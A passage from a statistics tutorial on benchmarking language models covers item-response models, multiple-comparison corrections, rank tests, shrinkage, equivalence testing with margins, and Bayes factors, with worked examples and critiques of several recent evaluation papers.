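|---|---|---|
| Effects add up in log-odds | One figure for the gap at each level, whatever the mix of items | A change in the gap may come from the measurement scale |
| An item is equally hard for every model | Item difficulty cancels when models answer the same items | A model's own strengths and weaknesses look like inconsistency |
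| Item effects follow a normal distribution | One standard deviation replaces 460 separate difficulties, and conclusions extend to similar items | Predicted scores on new items are wrong |
| Answers are independent given these terms | Every answer counts as new information | Standard errors are usually too small |

Replacing the normal distribution with a free parameter for each item would double the estimated gap on the easy items from 1.30 to 2.60, because with two models and one answer each, every item's difficulty would be estimated from only two answers. It would also make *γ* impossible to estimate, since the item parameters would absorb the difference between the levels.

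With more models, *α* and *δ* become sets of coefficients, one for each model except the baseline. The analyst can then check whether any of the gaps change with difficulty by testing in one step whether all the *δ*s are zero. For a claim about system size, the logarithm of size replaces the separate model effects, and the regression needs extra terms for differences between models and families, as the INCLUDE-2.0 analysis showed.

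### The Rasch model and item discrimination

Without the difficulty level and the product term, only the model and item effects remain. This is the Rasch model from educational testing, which Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, write as

log-odds = *θₘ* + *βᵢ*,

where *θₘ* is the overall performance of model *m* and *βᵢ* is the easiness of item *i*. Because *βᵢ* cancels from the gap between two models, the Rasch model assumes that difficulty doesn't change the gap in log-odds, and an analyst who wants to test this has to add the product term.

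The two-parameter model adds a discrimination *aᵢ* for each item:

log-odds = *aᵢ*(*θₘ* + *βᵢ*).

Discrimination, *a*, measures how sharply an item separates strong models from weak ones. If two models have *θ* of 0 and 1 and an item has *β* of 0, their chances of success are 50% and 88% when *a* is 2. When *a* is 0.5, they are 50% and 62%.

Another possible explanation for a gap that changes with difficulty is therefore that hard items discriminate less, perhaps because more of them have ambiguous wording or wrong answer keys. In the running example, the item-level gap is 0.92 on hard items and 1.30 on easy ones, which is consistent with hard items discriminating about 70% as well as easy ones. We can't tell from two models whether that is the reason. With many models, low discrimination would shrink every gap by the same proportion, whereas a weakness particular to one model would change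 only the gaps that involve it. Luo and colleagues note that the two-parameter model ranks the AI models in the same order on every item, so it can't describe one model leading on easy items and another on hard ones.

The extra parameters don't always help. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI systems rediscover known software vulnerabilities, and compares versions of both models by how well they predict results left out of the fit. Adding discrimination made the predictions slightly worse, by 5.6 units of log predictive density with a standard error of 6.3, which gives no reason to prefer the more complicated model.

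### Narrower intervals from 22 models

NIST fitted logistic mixed models to the answers of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual knowledge test. On GPQA-Diamond, the simple average with its usual standard error gave the widest intervals for generalized accuracy. Using repeated attempts at each question narrowed the intervals, and the mixed model narrowed them further, with similar estimates of accuracy.

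The extra precision of a mixed model depends on extra assumptions. NIST found the advantage when those assumptions matched the data, and notes that analysts can check some of them. A narrow interval from a mixed model is therefore less reliable than an equally narrow one obtained by adding questions.

Mixed models also separate data noise from prediction noise, and NIST used them this way to compare the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard and the languages in Global-MMLU Lite. For the running example, the fitted mixed model implies that each kind of noise makes up roughly half of the small model's variance. The small model answered each item only once, so the mixed model uses the large model's answers as evidence of how hard each item is. If the small model is unusually good at particular items, the calculation wrongly counts that as prediction noise, and only repeated attempts at each item would reveal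 the error.

### Leaving out the item effect

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six older open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on the same 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions in 14 subjects. The models scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. The paper's mixed model is linear instead of logistic, so it measures gaps in percentage points. A product term in such a model would also measure the change in the gap in percentage points.

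The first attempt included a random effect only for the subject, and the standard error of a gap was 1.57 points. Adding an effect for each question reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from an ordinary paired comparison. The subject effect hardly helps because every model answers questions from every subject, so the effect cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's. Without the question effect, the regression treats two models' answers to the same question as unrelated after allowing for the subject, which loses as much precision as discarding almost a third of the questions.

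*Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) may have the same problem. It used a logistic mixed model to compare several language models with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on a series of yes/no questions about each of 200 research papers. An item here is one question about one paper. The regression has an effect for each question and each paper but not for each item, although a question may be easy to answer about one paper and hard about another. The comparisons could therefore be less precise than the data allow.

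The paper retains the null hypothesis "that there is no evidence of a difference" between four of the models and Gemini. This confuses a hypothesis about the models, that they perform equally, with a statement about the evidence. The regression also has no interaction term between model and question, so it can't show whether a model's gap from Gemini varies between questions.

### Many pairs of models

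Six models form 15 pairs. In Mandujano Reyes's data, five of the 15 differences were significant at the 0.05 level in both paired and unpaired tests. Only three remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

The correction matters because every test of a true null hypothesis has its own 5% chance of a false positive. The next table covers the case where all the models are equally good and their scores have equal standard errors and correlations.

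| Models | Pairs | False positives expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.3 | 20% |
| 6 | 15 | 0.75 | 37% |
| 10 | 45 | 2.3 | 63% |
| 22 | 231 | 11.6 | 94% |

Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering 400 questions and found a significant difference between at least one pair in 19% of 2,000 repetitions. If the six pairwise tests were independent, the rate would be 26%. The simulated rate is lower because pairs share models, so one model's lucky score tends to produce several false positives at once.

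The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, *K*, and counts a difference as significant only if its p-value is below the result. Holm's procedure has the same guarantee but finds more real differences. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/*K*, the next with 0.05/(*K* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one that fails.

To see why Holm's procedure works, suppose *T* of the null hypotheses are true. When the procedure first reaches one of them, at least *T* tests remain, so the cut-off is at most 0.05/*T*. The chance that any of the *T* true hypotheses has a p-value that low is at most *T* × 0.05/*T*, or 5%. This argument holds however the tests are correlated.

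The choice between the Bonferroni and Holm corrections changes one of Mandujano Reyes's results. The mixed model gave a p-value of 0.0034 for the gap between Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B. The paper compares this with the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.05/15, or 0.0033, and concludes that the mixed model confirms only two of the three surviving gaps. Under Holm's procedure, once the two smaller p-values have passed, the cut-off for the third is 0.05/13, or 0.0038, so all three gaps are significant.

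Correction makes false positives rarer and false negatives more common. An author who wanted to report "no effect of difficulty" could therefore make that result more likely just by testing more pairs and correcting for all of them.

Researchers can avoid much of this loss by making fewer comparisons. With six models, one of them a baseline, testing whether any of the others differs from the baseline takes five comparisons instead of the 15 needed to compare every pair. Dunnett's test, which *Beyond State-of-the-Art* used, is designed for comparisons with a baseline. To check whether any gap between models changes with difficulty, researchers can test all the product terms at once instead of running 15 separate tests.

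Picking the top model on a leaderboard involves many comparisons, even when no significance tests are reported. *The Leaderboard Lottery* simulated benchmarks based on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that the reported winner was actually the best model only 0–58% of the time, depending on the benchmark. It proposes reporting a set of plausible winners, designed to contain the best model at least 95% of the time.

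### Whole tasks as the unit

For studies that publish only one score per model and task, *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommends tests that count each task as one observation. The sample size is then the number of tasks, regardless of how many items each task contains.

For two models, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test. The analyst ranks the gaps between the two models' scores on each task from smallest to largest, ignoring which model is ahead, then adds up the ranks of the tasks on which each model did better. Demšar's example compares two versions of C4.5, a decision-tree learner, on 14 data sets. The ranks add up to 93 for the version with a tuned setting and 12 for the other. With 14 data sets, the smaller sum must be 21 or less to be significant at the 0.05 level, so the tuned version was significantly better.

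For more than two models there is the Friedman test, which ranks all the models within each task and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. With *k* models, *N* tasks and average ranks *Rⱼ*, the statistic is

(12*N*/(*k*(*k* + 1))) × (Σ*Rⱼ*² − *k*(*k* + 1)²/4).

Demšar applied the Friedman test to four versions of C4.5, whose average ranks on the 14 data sets were 1.96, 2.00, 2.89 and 3.14. The statistic was 9.28, which is significant after a standard adjustment. But in the follow-up test that compares all pairs, two average ranks must differ by at least 1.25 to be significantly different, and even the best and worst differed by only 1.18. Demšar could therefore conclude that some of the versions differ, but not which ones.

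Comparing the other three versions only with the original C4.5 gave p-values of 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607. The first two are below Holm's cut-offs of 0.017 and 0.025, so they are significant. Bonferroni uses a cut-off of 0.017 for every comparison, so only the first would be significant. García and Herrera (2008) later proposed more powerful procedures for studies that need to compare every pair.

These tests assess whether one model is generally better across tasks. To test whether difficulty changes the gap between models, the analyst can calculate the gap on each task and use a similar rank test to compare the gaps on easy tasks with those on hard ones. Three tasks at each level are too few, because even if all three hard gaps exceeded all three easy ones, the exact two-sided p-value would be 0.10. With four tasks at each level, the smallest possible value is 0.03. A study with only one easy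 and one hard benchmark cannot reach significance with this test.

Demšar also warns against counting only the tasks on which a gap is significant. Suppose algorithm A beats algorithm B on each of 1,000 data sets, but never significantly. Counting significant wins gives a score of 0 to 0, although it is practically impossible for A to win 1,000 times in a row by luck. Non-significant results can therefore be strong evidence of a difference when they all favour the same algorithm.

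The main weakness of these tests is that they ignore how precisely each task measures the gap. Demšar states that he doesn't record the variance of the scores and assumes each task has enough data to be reliable. In the running example, the hard gap of 10 points would rank above the easy gap of 8 points, even though its standard error is more than three times as large. Small tasks produce the largest gaps by chance, in both directions, so they tend to get the highest ranks.

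In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) object that the signed-ranks test treats gaps with different standard errors as equally uncertain. This makes the test inefficient, but it doesn't necessarily create false positives. If two models are equally good on every task, each is about as likely as the other to score higher by chance on any given task, whatever the task's size.

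Giving tasks equal weight can also make sense when the goal is to compare models on a typical task. A benchmark with 10,000 questions then shouldn't count 100 times as much as one with 100. Demšar prefers ranks partly because a 5-point gap may mean different things on different tasks.

### Weighting tasks by their precision

A hierarchical model uses the standard errors and still treats tasks as a sample. In a simplified form, the measured gap on task *i* is the true gap *δᵢ* plus random error with standard error *SEᵢ*, and the true gaps vary around an average *δ*₀ with standard deviation *τ*. The estimate for each task is then

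*w* × measured gap + (1 − *w*) × *δ*₀, with *w* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *SEᵢ*²).

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each task's gap towards the average, and pulls imprecise gaps the most. Corani and colleagues show that it reduces the average squared error of the estimates.

Shrinkage can mislead when the hard tasks are the small ones. Suppose the easy and hard items of the running example are two tasks in a large collection. Across the tasks in that collection, the large model's lead averages 5 points, with a standard deviation of 3.

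| Task | Measured gap | Standard error | Weight on measured gap | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 easy items | 8 points | 1.8 | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 60 hard items | 10 points | 6.1 | 19% | 6.0 points |

The hard task had the larger measured gap but has the smaller estimate, only because it has fewer items. Each estimate may be a better guess for its own task, but we learn little about the effect of difficulty by comparing them. Replacing *δ*₀ with *δ*₀ + *δ*₁ × *hard* fixes this by letting the average gap differ between difficulty levels, and *δ*₁ then estimates the change in the gap.

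The full model of Corani and colleagues is Bayesian, with prior distributions for the average gap and for the spread of gaps across tasks. It gives the probability that, on a new task, the first method will be better, the second will be better, or the two will be within a chosen margin of each other, such as 1 point.

In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) argue that such probabilities should replace significance tests. They compared two classification methods, naive Bayes and its refinement AODE, on 54 data sets and found a significant difference on 19. On two of the others, the p-values were 0.62 and 0.60, but the results were much more concentrated around zero on one than on the other. The p-values don't show this difference, which matters for judging whether the methods are equivalent. They conclude that when a test doesn't reject the null hypothesis, "no conclusion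 can be made".

This is true of the test alone, but their example is a weaker argument for Bayesian methods in particular, because ordinary confidence intervals would also show the difference between the two data sets. The hierarchical model's more distinctive advantage is that it uses all the tasks together and predicts results on new ones.

However, the model depends on prior assumptions. Corani and colleagues found that their results were somewhat sensitive to the prior for how often extreme tasks occur. They also acknowledge that the model is less likely than the signed-ranks test to detect a real difference. Priors matter most when there are few tasks, because the data then provide little information about *τ*.

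There is also a practical reason for Bayesian fitting. *DEPART* (2026), a study of how language models' performance varies between languages, reports that the usual maximum-likelihood software often fails to find a solution when a complicated mixed model has sparse data. Sometimes the software finds a solution that is useless. In an early version of a simulation, Mandujano Reyes generated related items, but the fitted model estimated the variation between clusters as zero, which reduced it to an ordinary regression without warning. Analysts should therefore check the estimated variances before trusting the standard errors.

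### When rankings change from subject to subject

In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) calculated an interval for each model's rank on each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. They compared 15 models, averaging each model's results over 100 versions of the prompt. To find a model's best and worst plausible rank, they tested that model against the other 14 and applied Holm's procedure. The models fell into several distinct groups in high-school macroeconomics, but their intervals overlapped almost completely in abstract algebra.

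The paper calls the models "statistically interchangeable" in abstract algebra, which goes beyond the evidence, because the tests may have had too little power to detect a difference. MMLU has only 100 abstract algebra questions, compared with 390 in high-school macroeconomics, and with 14 comparisons in each direction, the smallest one-sided p-value has to be below 0.0018 to be significant.

Neuhof and Benjamini conclude in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* that model rankings vary substantially between MMLU subjects. This is a problem for claims about difficulty, because an easy and a hard benchmark usually differ in subject too. Suppose the gap between two models varies between tasks of equal difficulty with a standard deviation of 5 points. If a study has one easy and one hard task, the change in the gap between them has a standard error of at least √(5² + 5²), or 7.1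 points, however many items each task contains. With ten tasks at each level, the error from variation between tasks falls to 2.2 points.

A mixed model can include this variation through a random effect for each combination of AI model and task, but only if there are several tasks at each difficulty level. With only one task per level, an analyst cannot separate an effect of difficulty from an effect of the particular tasks.

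Neuhof and Benjamini also predict each model's rank on a new task from its ranks on the tasks already tested, assuming that all the tasks come from the same distribution. Their guarantee for the MMLU predictions is weak, since it only requires the intervals to contain the true rank at least 45% of the time.

### Items that suit one model

Luo and colleagues studied 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard and found large differences that neither the Rasch model nor item discrimination can describe. A model based on Phi-3 got 3,253 items right and a version of DeepSeek-R1 got 3,239, but on 2,158 items exactly one of the two was right.

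A paired test of the Phi and DeepSeek models' overall scores gives a gap of 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from about −1.3 to +1.8. This is fairly precise evidence that their averages are nearly the same. But the Phi model scored 92% to the DeepSeek model's 56% on a task about the order of adjectives, and the DeepSeek model led by 56% to 22% on a task about geometric shapes. A precise null result for an average therefore does not rule out large gaps in opposite directions on individual tasks.

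Some of these differences have little to do with reasoning ability. In a task about who is telling the truth, one model was right on all 122 items whose answer was "Yes" and wrong on all 128 whose answer was "No". Another model had exactly the opposite results. If "No" were the right answer more often on a benchmark's hard items than on its easy ones, the second model would seem to handle difficulty better.

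Luo and colleagues extend the Rasch model by placing models and items on a map. The log-odds of success are *θₘ* + *βᵢ* minus the distance between the model and the item, so each model does better on items near it. They also estimate how much each model gains or loses from particular correct answers. When they removed these gains and losses from the scores, the Phi model fell from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th.

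Adjusting a ranking doesn't always make it more accurate. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues ranked 17 models by their choices between answer labels such as A and B, then compared this ranking with one based on the text of the answers. The two agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Adjusting for label preferences lowered the correlation to 0.88.

Model-specific strengths bias a claim about difficulty only if they are related to difficulty, as in the example of the "No" answers. Otherwise they mainly add to the gap noise that a paired standard error already includes. Analysts can check for such a relation by adding each item's subject, format or correct answer to the regression and seeing whether *δ* changes.

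### Repeated runs and noisy answers

When AI models attempt each item several times, a Rasch model usually treats the attempts as independent, given the AI model's ability and the item's difficulty. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found more variation than this assumption predicts on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. Accounting for the extra variation hardly changed the rankings, with correlations of at least 0.995, but the standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

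Their solution is a beta-binomial model, in which each combination of model and item has its own success rate, drawn from a distribution around the Rasch prediction. A parameter *κ* controls how tightly the rates cluster. For *K* attempts, the variance of the number of successes is larger than under independence by a factor of

1 + (*K* − 1)/(*κ* + 1).

If *κ* is 4, five attempts have 1.8 times the variance the Rasch model predicts, so they carry as much information as 2.8 independent attempts. In *HoF-Bench*, this change improved the predictions by 155 units with a standard error of 21, far more than adding discrimination did.

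Excess variation and model-specific item effects are largely the same thing. If an AI model is unusually good at an item, it will keep succeeding on it, so its attempts will be more alike than a Rasch model predicts. Standard errors computed from item averages already include this extra variation, so they avoid underestimating uncertainty without a beta-binomial model. With only one attempt per item, the excess variation cannot be detected, and an item with a fitted 60% chance of success may be one that the AI model always solves or never solves.

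Wang points out that leaderboards with one error bar per model lose information about particular pairs, because the gap between two similar models may be much less noisy than the gap between either of them and a very different baseline. A Rasch model has the same limitation. It assumes that two models agree on items only because the items are easy or hard for all models, but two versions of one model may also share particular strengths and mistakes. If they do, the standard error of the gap between them will be too large, and the analysis may miss a real difference. Adding a random effect for each combination of model family and item helps, as does checking important pairs with an ordinary paired comparison.

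## When the evidence supports saying that difficulty has no effect

To support the claim that difficulty has no effect on the gap between models, a study needs a test designed for that purpose and usually far more items than the running example has. Finding no significant change in the gap is not enough, though researchers are often tempted to report it as no effect. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* finds the same problem in that field, where over 72% of the top-journal abstracts that report a non-significant finding present it as the absence of any meaningful relationship.

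### The argument from a non-significant test

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

| Step | What it needs | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| The change in the gap was not significant | A direct test of the change, with a valid standard error | True: 2 points, p = 0.75 |
| A change large enough to matter would have been significant | High power for a change of a stated size | False: 12% power for a 5-point change |
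| The labels and scores could have shown such a change | Labels that track difficulty, and scores away from the floor and ceiling | Plausible: scores fall by about 50 points, and the lowest is 30% |
| So difficulty has no effect on the gap | A limit on how large a change counts as none | Doesn't follow |

A non-significant result is weak evidence of no change here, mainly because the test has low power. The test would give such a result 95% of the time if the true change were zero and 88% of the time if it were 5 points. Someone who considered these two possibilities equally likely beforehand should therefore become only 52% confident that the change is zero. If the test had 80% power to detect a 5-point change, the same result would justify 83% confidence.

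Even when a study has high power, a nonsignificant result doesn't fully justify saying that difficulty has no effect. As Hoenig and Heisey pointed out, the confidence interval can still include effects that the study had high power to detect.

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, criticised a trial with very low power that compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. It had only 100 patients, although the reported sample-size calculation gave 1,800. If the treatments had differed by the amount the trial's doctors considered worthwhile, the trial would have had a 5% chance of a significant result, about the same as the chance of a false alarm. The doctors concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the 95% interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

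Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after heart attacks. Only five had statistically significant results, but all 24 together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. The non-significant results delayed recognition of streptokinase's value.

The premise about labels and scores needs its own evidence, which a comparison with a known difference can provide. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ways of choosing which parts of a language model process each piece of text. It also included a design of another type to check that its measurements could reveal a difference. That design's prediction error was 0.033 lower than the best main variant's, with a 90% interval from 0.025 to 0.041. A study of difficulty could similarly include a pair of models whose gap is known to change between the study's easy and hard levels.

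Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is too strong. *Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero without measuring the whole population. A sample of items can at most support the claim that any change is smaller than some stated size.

### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence margin is the largest difference that would still be unimportant. Researchers should fix it before they see the data. They usually test against it with two one-sided tests (TOST). Lakens (2017) explained this procedure to psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*, and Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) recommend it to life scientists in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*.

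TOST reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypotheses are that the true change is at or below −*m* and that it is at or above +*m*, where *m* is the margin. If *d* is the observed change and *SE* its standard error, the analyst rejects them when

(*d* + *m*)/*SE* > 1.645 and (*m* − *d*)/*SE* > 1.645.

The number 1.645 cuts off 5% in one tail of a normal distribution. The conditions can be rearranged as *d* − 1.645 × *SE* > −*m* and *d* + 1.645 × *SE* < *m*, so the analyst can declare equivalence exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −*m* and +*m*. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test has its own 5% error rate. These error rates don't add up, since the true change can't be both below −*m* and above +*m*.

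With a margin of 5 points, the running example gives test statistics of (2 + 5)/6.4 = 1.09 and (5 − 2)/6.4 = 0.47. The one-sided p-values are 0.14 and 0.32, and both would have to be below 0.05 to conclude that the change is negligible. The 90% interval runs from −8.5 to +12.5 points. The data therefore show neither that the gap changes with difficulty nor that any change is negligible.

No set of answers with this standard error could have shown equivalence, because the interval is 21 points wide and has to fit into a range of 10. With equal numbers of easy and hard items, the number needed for 80% power if the true change is zero is

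items per level = 8.56 × (*v*(easy) + *v*(hard))/*m*²,

where *v* is again the variance of the item-by-item differences and 8.56 is (1.645 + 1.28)². The 1.28 allows for a 10% chance that the interval extends past the margin at one end and a 10% chance that it does at the other. For a 5-point margin, this gives about 1,220 items per level, compared with 1,120 to detect a 5-point change. Halving the margin to 2.5 points raises it to about 4,900.

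These figures are optimistic because they assume the true change is exactly zero. If the true change were 2 points, showing that it is below 5 would take about 2,450 items per level. The number of items needed grows without limit as the true change approaches the 5-point margin.

A test for a difference and a test for equivalence can produce four combinations of results. The top row is the running example and the others are invented.

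| Observed change and standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significant? | Equivalent within 5 points? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ± 6.4 | −10.5 to 14.5 | −8.5 to 12.5 | No | No | Inconclusive |
| 1 ± 1.7 | −2.3 to 4.3 | −1.8 to 3.8 | No | Yes | Any change is negligible |
| 2 ± 0.7 | 0.6 to 3.4 | 0.8 to 3.2 | Yes | Yes | A real but negligible change |
| 9 ± 1.7 | 5.7 to 12.3 | 6.2 to 11.8 | Yes | No | A change that matters |

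An effect can be both significant and negligible because one test is for whether the change differs from zero and the other is for whether it is smaller than 5 points. A study would need about 7,000 items per level to get the standard error of 0.7 in that row.

A significant result that fails the equivalence test doesn't always show a change that matters. If the change were 5 points with a standard error of 1.7, the 95% interval would run from 1.7 to 8.3. Difficulty would then affect the gap, but perhaps only negligibly. For such cases, Isager and Fitzgerald (2024) recommend three-sided testing, which checks whether an effect is significantly below the margin's lower limit, within the margin or above its upper limit.

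An analyst who ignores clusters or counts repeated attempts as separate items gets a standard error that is too small. This leads to too many findings of a difference in an ordinary test, and to false claims of no effect in an equivalence test. Mislabelled difficulty also leads to false claims of no effect, because it pulls the estimated change towards zero.

### Choosing and defending a margin

Tomek and colleagues say no universal rule can set a margin, because the right margin depends on the context and on how people will use the result. They find this subjectivity acceptable if researchers state the margin prominently and justify it.

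A practical consequence is usually the best justification for the size below which a difference counts as negligible. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from back pain, which patients rate on a 100-millimetre line. They start to report feeling slightly better, instead of the same, at a difference of 9 millimetres, so a smaller one can count as negligible.

For AI models, the consequence could be a purchasing decision. Suppose a company will pay for the large model as long as it leads by at least 3 points. If it leads by 8 points on easy tasks, the lead can shrink by up to 5 on hard tasks without changing the decision. This justifies a 5-point limit on how much the lead can shrink, but no limit on how much it can grow, because a larger lead would never be a reason to stop paying. The company therefore needs only the test against −5, which the running example also fails (p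 = 0.14).

A margin can also come from a theory. Tomek and colleagues imagine a drug that halves the force of a muscle, perhaps by making it more acidic. Earlier work suggests that this would take a fall of about 0.3 pH units, so they propose a margin of 0.1. If the measured change is within 0.1, acidity alone can't explain the loss of force. In the running example, the theory that size helps only on easy tasks predicts a change of −8 points, so a margin of 8 or more would be useless for testing it. A margin a third the size of the predicted change, about 2.7 points, would require roughly 4,200 items per level.

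Recent AI papers often defend a margin by comparing it with another quantity. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because its groups of models differ by 30 to 48 points, and also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point quality scale because this is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and less than the typical disagreement between human raters. Both margins may be reasonable, but these comparisons don't show that they are. A difference can matter even if it is much smaller than another one. Raters may disagree by many points about one passage, while an average over hundreds of passages reveals a smaller difference that readers would care about.

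The worst choice is to base the margin on the study's own precision. *Effects of self-administered binaural beats on meditative and introspective states* set its margin to the effect that its smallest group, 24 people, could detect with 80% power in a one-sided test. Under this rule, the less data a study has, the larger the effects that count as negligible. In the running example, the margin would be 2.49 × 6.4, or about 16 points. The 90% interval fits inside this margin, so by this rule 60 hard items would be enough to conclude that difficulty has no effect, even though the interval includes values at which the large model's lead disappears completely.

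An equivalence test also needs strong enough data, even when its margin is well chosen. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested for equivalence within a sensible margin of 5 points, the smallest effect it would attribute to a competing explanation. But the test used only three run averages per condition, because the study had not linked the results for individual items across conditions. With those links, the study could have run a paired test on 5,000 items without any new model runs.

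A small change in the margin can change the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* compared ten pairs of designs and found five equivalent within 0.02 units of prediction error and all ten within 0.03. It also reports a margin of 0.05, which seems too wide for that study. Even the design included to show a difference would count as equivalent at that margin, because its interval ends at 0.041.

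Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that researchers can rarely justify any margin objectively. They propose reporting the smallest margin that the data support, so that readers can compare it with their own. A simple version is whichever end of the 90% interval is further from zero. In the running example this is 12.5 points, and "any change is probably below 12.5 points" is much harder to misread than "no significant effect". Letting readers decide what counts as negligible suits a published benchmark with many kinds of user, but a company choosing a model still needs to set its own limit.

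A margin also applies only to the measurement scale on which it is set. A model's lead that is constant in log-odds can still change by more than 5 percentage points between difficulty levels.

### Bayes factors and posterior probabilities

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. For a claim of no effect, one hypothesis is that the true change is zero. The other is that difficulty does matter, and it requires a prior distribution to specify which changes are plausible.

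Suppose that, if difficulty matters, the true change follows a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. Observed changes would then have a standard deviation of √(6.4² + 10²), or 11.9 points, because sampling error adds to the real variation. If the true change is zero, their standard deviation is 6.4 points. At the observed change of 2 points, the probability density is 0.060 if the true change is zero and 0.033 if difficulty matters. The Bayes factor is the ratio of these densities, 1.8 in favour of zero.

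Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. If a zero effect and a non-zero effect seemed equally likely beforehand, a Bayes factor of 1.8 raises the probability of a zero effect from 50% to 64%. This is weak evidence by a common convention, which treats a Bayes factor above 3 as substantial evidence and one above 10 as strong.

Another Bayesian approach leaves out the separate hypothesis that the change is exactly zero and calculates the probability that the change is within the margin. With the same prior, this probability is 38% before the data and 63% after. The results of both approaches depend on the prior.

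| Standard deviation of the prior | Bayes factor in favour of zero | Probability of a change within 5 points, before the data | After the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.2 | 68% | 79% |
| 10 points | 1.8 | 38% | 63% |
| 20 points | 3.2 | 20% | 57% |

As the prior gets wider, the Bayes factor favours zero more strongly, while the probability of a negligible change falls. A wide prior puts most of its probability on large changes, so an observed change of 2 points fits zero better than it fits the prior. An author who wanted "substantial evidence" that difficulty has no effect could get it from the running example just by assuming that changes of 20 points are typical.

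A posterior probability can mislead in the opposite way. With a prior standard deviation of 2 points, the probability of a change within 5 points would be 99% before the models answered any questions. Researchers should therefore choose the prior before seeing the results, base it on earlier studies where they can, and report the results under other reasonable priors.

Bayes factors and equivalence tests can disagree because they test different claims. The study with a 2-point change and a standard error of 0.7 shows equivalence within 5 points, but with a prior standard deviation of 5 points, its Bayes factor is 7.6 against zero change. Both results are right, since the change is probably real but small. The equivalence test is usually more useful for claims about difficulty, because few people have reason to believe that the gap between two different models stays exactly constant. It also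 limits false claims of equivalence to 5%, which a cut-off for the Bayes factor doesn't guarantee. A Bayes factor, however, can measure evidence for either hypothesis on one scale.

Equivalence tests and Bayes factors are both much stricter than checking for a non-significant result. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of "null results"*, re-examined 15 null findings from cancer biology that other laboratories had repeated. The replication project counted a repetition as successful if both studies were non-significant, which a laboratory can nearly always achieve by using a small enough sample. By that standard, 11 of the 15 succeeded. Only four showed equivalence in both studies, even with a generous margin, and only one had a Bayes factor above 3 in favour of no effect in both. Most of the others were inconclusive.

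### Claims of "negligible degradation"

Developers often compress language models to make them cheaper to run, typically by storing their parameters with less precision. They report that the compressed model performs about as well as the original, which is a claim of equivalence. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 17 such claims from papers, model descriptions and software documentation, and found 16 eligible.

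None of the 16 stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a measured result. None released item-level results for the tasks the claim was about, so outside researchers could not run a paired test. Five gave too little information for any numerical assessment.

For the other 11 papers, Singh applied a 2-point margin and used similar compressed models to estimate how often the two versions would disagree on an item. Ten of the papers had enough items. The paper on GPTQ, a widely used compression method, had 1,838 items, but Singh's formula required 2,010. A slightly lower disagreement rate would make 1,838 items enough, so Singh treats this result as uncertain.

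However, Singh's formula is too lenient. It is meant to give 80% power but uses 0.84 where the calculation above uses 1.28, so it gives only about 60% power when the true difference is zero. The GPTQ paper has too few items to meet the corrected requirement, which is about 2,780, or about 1,890 at the lower quartile of the disagreement rates. The other ten still have enough items. Their main failing is in reporting, and naming a margin and publishing a file of results would have fixed much of it.

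Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons for which item-level results were public. At the 2-point margin, about 7% showed equivalence, 23% showed a significant difference and 71% showed neither. Many of these comparisons cover a single subject within a benchmark, so they have few items. The large majority of non-significant results in this collection therefore don't support a claim of "no degradation".

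The number of questions needed depends on how often the models disagree, which does not necessarily increase with difficulty. In Singh's data, the typical disagreement rate was 14% on MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA, although GPQA was harder for the models. With the corrected formula, showing equivalence within 2 points would take about 3,000 questions from MMLU but only 1,040 from GPQA.

Two models with equivalent scores can still get different items right. This happened in 128 of the 145 comparisons where the compressed model and the original had exactly the same score. Someone who relies on a model for a specific kind of question may notice a switch from one to the other even when the average score doesn't change.

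### The same puzzles in English and Korean

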